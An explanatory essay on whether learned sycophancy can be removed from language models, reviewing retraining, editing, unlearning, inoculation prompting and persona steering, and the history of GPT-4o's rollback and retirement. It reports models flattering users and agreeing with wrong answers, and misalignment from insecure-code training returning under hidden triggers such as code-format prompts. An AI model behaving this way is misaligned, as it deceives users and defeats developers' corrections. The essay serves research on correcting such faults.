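In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained small models towards a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, then trained them the opposite way, then repeated the original training. The second stage quickly undid the first, however long the first had lasted. But the longer the first stage, the faster the models relearned the behaviour in the third, even when their measured behaviour had returned to its starting level. The same happened with bad behaviour, which a few steps of harmful training brought back in models that seemed to have lost it.

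Their theory explains why a correction might fade even if nobody rewards the old behaviour again. In its simplest form, for a single next word:

change in *p* ∝ *p* × (1 − *p*) × [*D* − *p* × *N* + (1 − *p*) × *M*]

Here *p* is the probability of a desired answer, and *D* is the push from the new training data. *N* and *M* measure how narrow the desired and undesired answers are, each calculated as the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words. *N* is 0.1 if the model has ten equally likely ways to begin a candid answer, and 1 if it has only one stock phrase. Suppose *p* is 0.9, *M* is 0.1 and the new data has nothing to do with candour, so *D* is 0. The bracket is then −0.08 with ten openings and −0.89 with one, so candour taught through a stock phrase fades much faster.

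As predicted, models in the experiments that had learned safe behaviour from narrower sets of examples lost it faster, even during training unrelated to safety. Developers should therefore use varied corrective examples. But the researchers did not test sycophancy, and their theory covers training on example answers, so it may not hold for a large company's reinforcement learning.

Other evidence suggests that good behaviour lasts longer if developers build it in early. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models that learned good behaviour during pretraining and kept it through further training on about 728 million tokens of ordinary material.

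Retraining can appear to remove a behaviour lastingly because of a quirk in the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful financial advice, then on safe advice, then on harmful advice again. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misbehaviour, and the model seemed to resist the second round of harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round brought the misbehaviour back.

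A corrected model may also misbehave only in situations that resemble its bad training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest replies, after which it answered ordinary questions almost without fault. But when the system prompt told it to format its answers as computer code, 0.41% of them were misaligned. Although this rate is low, it shows a problem that a standard test would miss. Similarly, the pigeons resumed pecking when the old screen colour returned.

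### Editing the model

A developer can alter the parts of a model that seem to produce the behaviour instead of retraining the whole model. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports that adjusting only the neurons most closely linked to sycophancy reduced it in two small models, with very little training data. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad zeroed a tiny set of weights, which also reduced sycophancy and left most other abilities intact, but made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components contribute to both yielding and updating, which would explain why editing is prone to the same overshoot as retraining.

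Unlearning aims to make a model lose an ability or piece of knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested it on Korean and on multiplication and division. Models that had unlearned these skills quickly regained them with further training. A new model, trained from random weights to imitate one that had unlearned a skill, relearned the skill much more slowly. If flattery behaves like these skills, the most durable way to unlearn it would be to train a replacement model, which comes close to removing the original.

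### Preventing the trait during training

Inoculation prompting tries to stop a model from acquiring a trait. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model replied in English but still often used capitals. This is probably because the instruction already led the model to answer in Spanish, so training did less to change its usual language.

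Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this on sycophancy. They trained a small model on maths conversations in which the user was always right and the model always praised them, which taught it to agree with wrong answers too. Most instructions stating that the user was correct reduced this effect. But the method can depend on a single word, since "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

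Attempts to undo learned behaviour can also leave hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The model behaved well without a system prompt but sometimes gave malicious answers when told to be "maximally truth-seeking". Training on the model's own answers, or including its reasoning, reduced such problems but did not always remove them.

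Another method uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. In preventative steering, the developer adds the sycophancy vector during training, so that training shifts the weights less towards sycophancy, and removes it afterwards. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models trained on sycophantic examples. Without steering, that training raised sycophancy scores to about 90% or more. With the strongest steering, the scores were still 28%, 60% and 76%. Steering also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, with some safety tests showing an increase and others a decrease.

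*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) also found that a moderate dose of a similar treatment reduced sycophancy, but a strong dose could make the model's answers worse.

None of these studies compares prevention with later repair on equal terms. Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vector while models were answering. This almost eliminated sycophancy, but they did it only with the original models, not those trained on sycophantic examples. Prevention also requires the developer to know which trait to expect, so Meta could hardly have inoculated its chatbot against needless goodbyes before anyone had noticed them.

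### What a rollback cannot restore

Rolling back to an earlier version restores all its weights exactly, so it is the most reliable way to remove the learned behaviour from the model. But it does not undo what happened to people while they used the faulty version, such as someone leaving their job because a chatbot praised a bad plan.

Users may also have come to expect praise. If they rate the restored model lower because it seems cold, training on those ratings will push the next version back towards flattery.

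Thumbs-ups for the faulty model's answers also stay in the company's records, and training a successor on them with the same weights could reproduce the fault. The answers may be risky training data too, because of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's text even if the text does not openly show them. A developer needs to record which version produced each answer and exclude the faulty version's answers from training. It should also check memory notes from that period, since a rollback doesn't delete them.

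A developer cannot roll back copies of a model that are outside its control. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone because it ran the model on its own computers. A company that lets people download a model's weights can publish a better version, but it cannot make them stop using the old one.

### How GPT-4o left ChatGPT

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT after the April 2025 rollback. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users, with no transition period (Willison, 2025). Users protested within hours, and many complained that the new model was colder. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised to bring GPT-4o back, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again. According to Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*, Altman called the sudden withdrawal of models that people relied on for work "a mistake" and promised plenty of notice if the company ever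 retired GPT-4o.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It added that newer models now met those needs, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on models more people used. The announcement did not give sycophancy as a reason. The 0.1% figure understates how many people might have wanted GPT-4o, because it was no longer the default and free users could not select it.

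After GPT-4o was retired, other companies could still use it through OpenAI's API, which lets their software call OpenAI's models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end on 14 January 2027. Caswell's *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (2026) reports that companies rarely delete retired models completely, so retiring a model, unlike killing a bear, may be reversible.

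Users' objections to retiring GPT-4o were partly practical. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other tasks. One person who ran a creative business called it a partner and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. Such users had spent months learning how to get good results from the model, and a successor's better test scores did not make up for losing the benefit of that effort.

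About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. A Reddit user quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. Others objected mainly to losing the choice of model. These complaints are serious, and users can want a warm chatbot without wanting a dishonest one. OpenAI had withdrawn the notoriously flattering version months before the protest, so users were not campaigning for its return.

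The posts came from only 381 accounts, which may not represent GPT-4o's users as a whole. Users' sense that the model helped them is also uncertain evidence that they benefited, as the three-week study of agreeable chatbots found. But the campaign lasted for months. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and some users tried to build their own versions before the model was retired. In October 2026 one supporter proposed that OpenAI release the weights, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Releasing them would preserve what these users valued, but OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model if it proved harmful.

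GPT-4o's history shows that reward can work in both directions. Users' ratings helped shape the model, and its warmth gave users a reason to return. Users became so attached to it that their pressure led OpenAI to reverse the first removal within days. The posts do not show how much of that attachment came from flattery rather than useful help.

OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. That feedback may have made the later models more pleasant without making them sycophantic, but it means that users' preferences outlasted GPT-4o. A company that retires a flattering model but keeps rewarding flattery may therefore produce another flattering model.

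### Whether removal is the only fix

A developer with saved versions of a model can undo learned behaviour without removing the model. It can restore a version from before the fault and change the rewards before training again. This takes the faulty version out of service, so one could call it removal, but people keep the chatbot and most of what they liked about it. If an old version is unavailable or too outdated, corrective training can reduce flattery a good deal, though nobody has shown that it reliably removes every trace.

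The claim is more plausible for systems that learn continuously, because it may be hard to find a version from before the fault. If each update in a five-hour cycle made flattery 0.1 percentage points more common, the rate would be 14.4 points higher after 30 days, or 144 updates. The company could run the same sycophancy test on its saved versions to find when the rise began. Restoring a version from that time would discard a month of useful learning, and the drift would start again unless the company changed the reward.

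Developers do not have to retire a continuously learning system if they keep old versions, pause the updates and correct the reward. If each user has a separate model, they need a saved version of each one. If only the memory has changed, deleting the notes may be enough. Developers without a clean version have to choose between corrective training, which may not last, and starting again with a new model.
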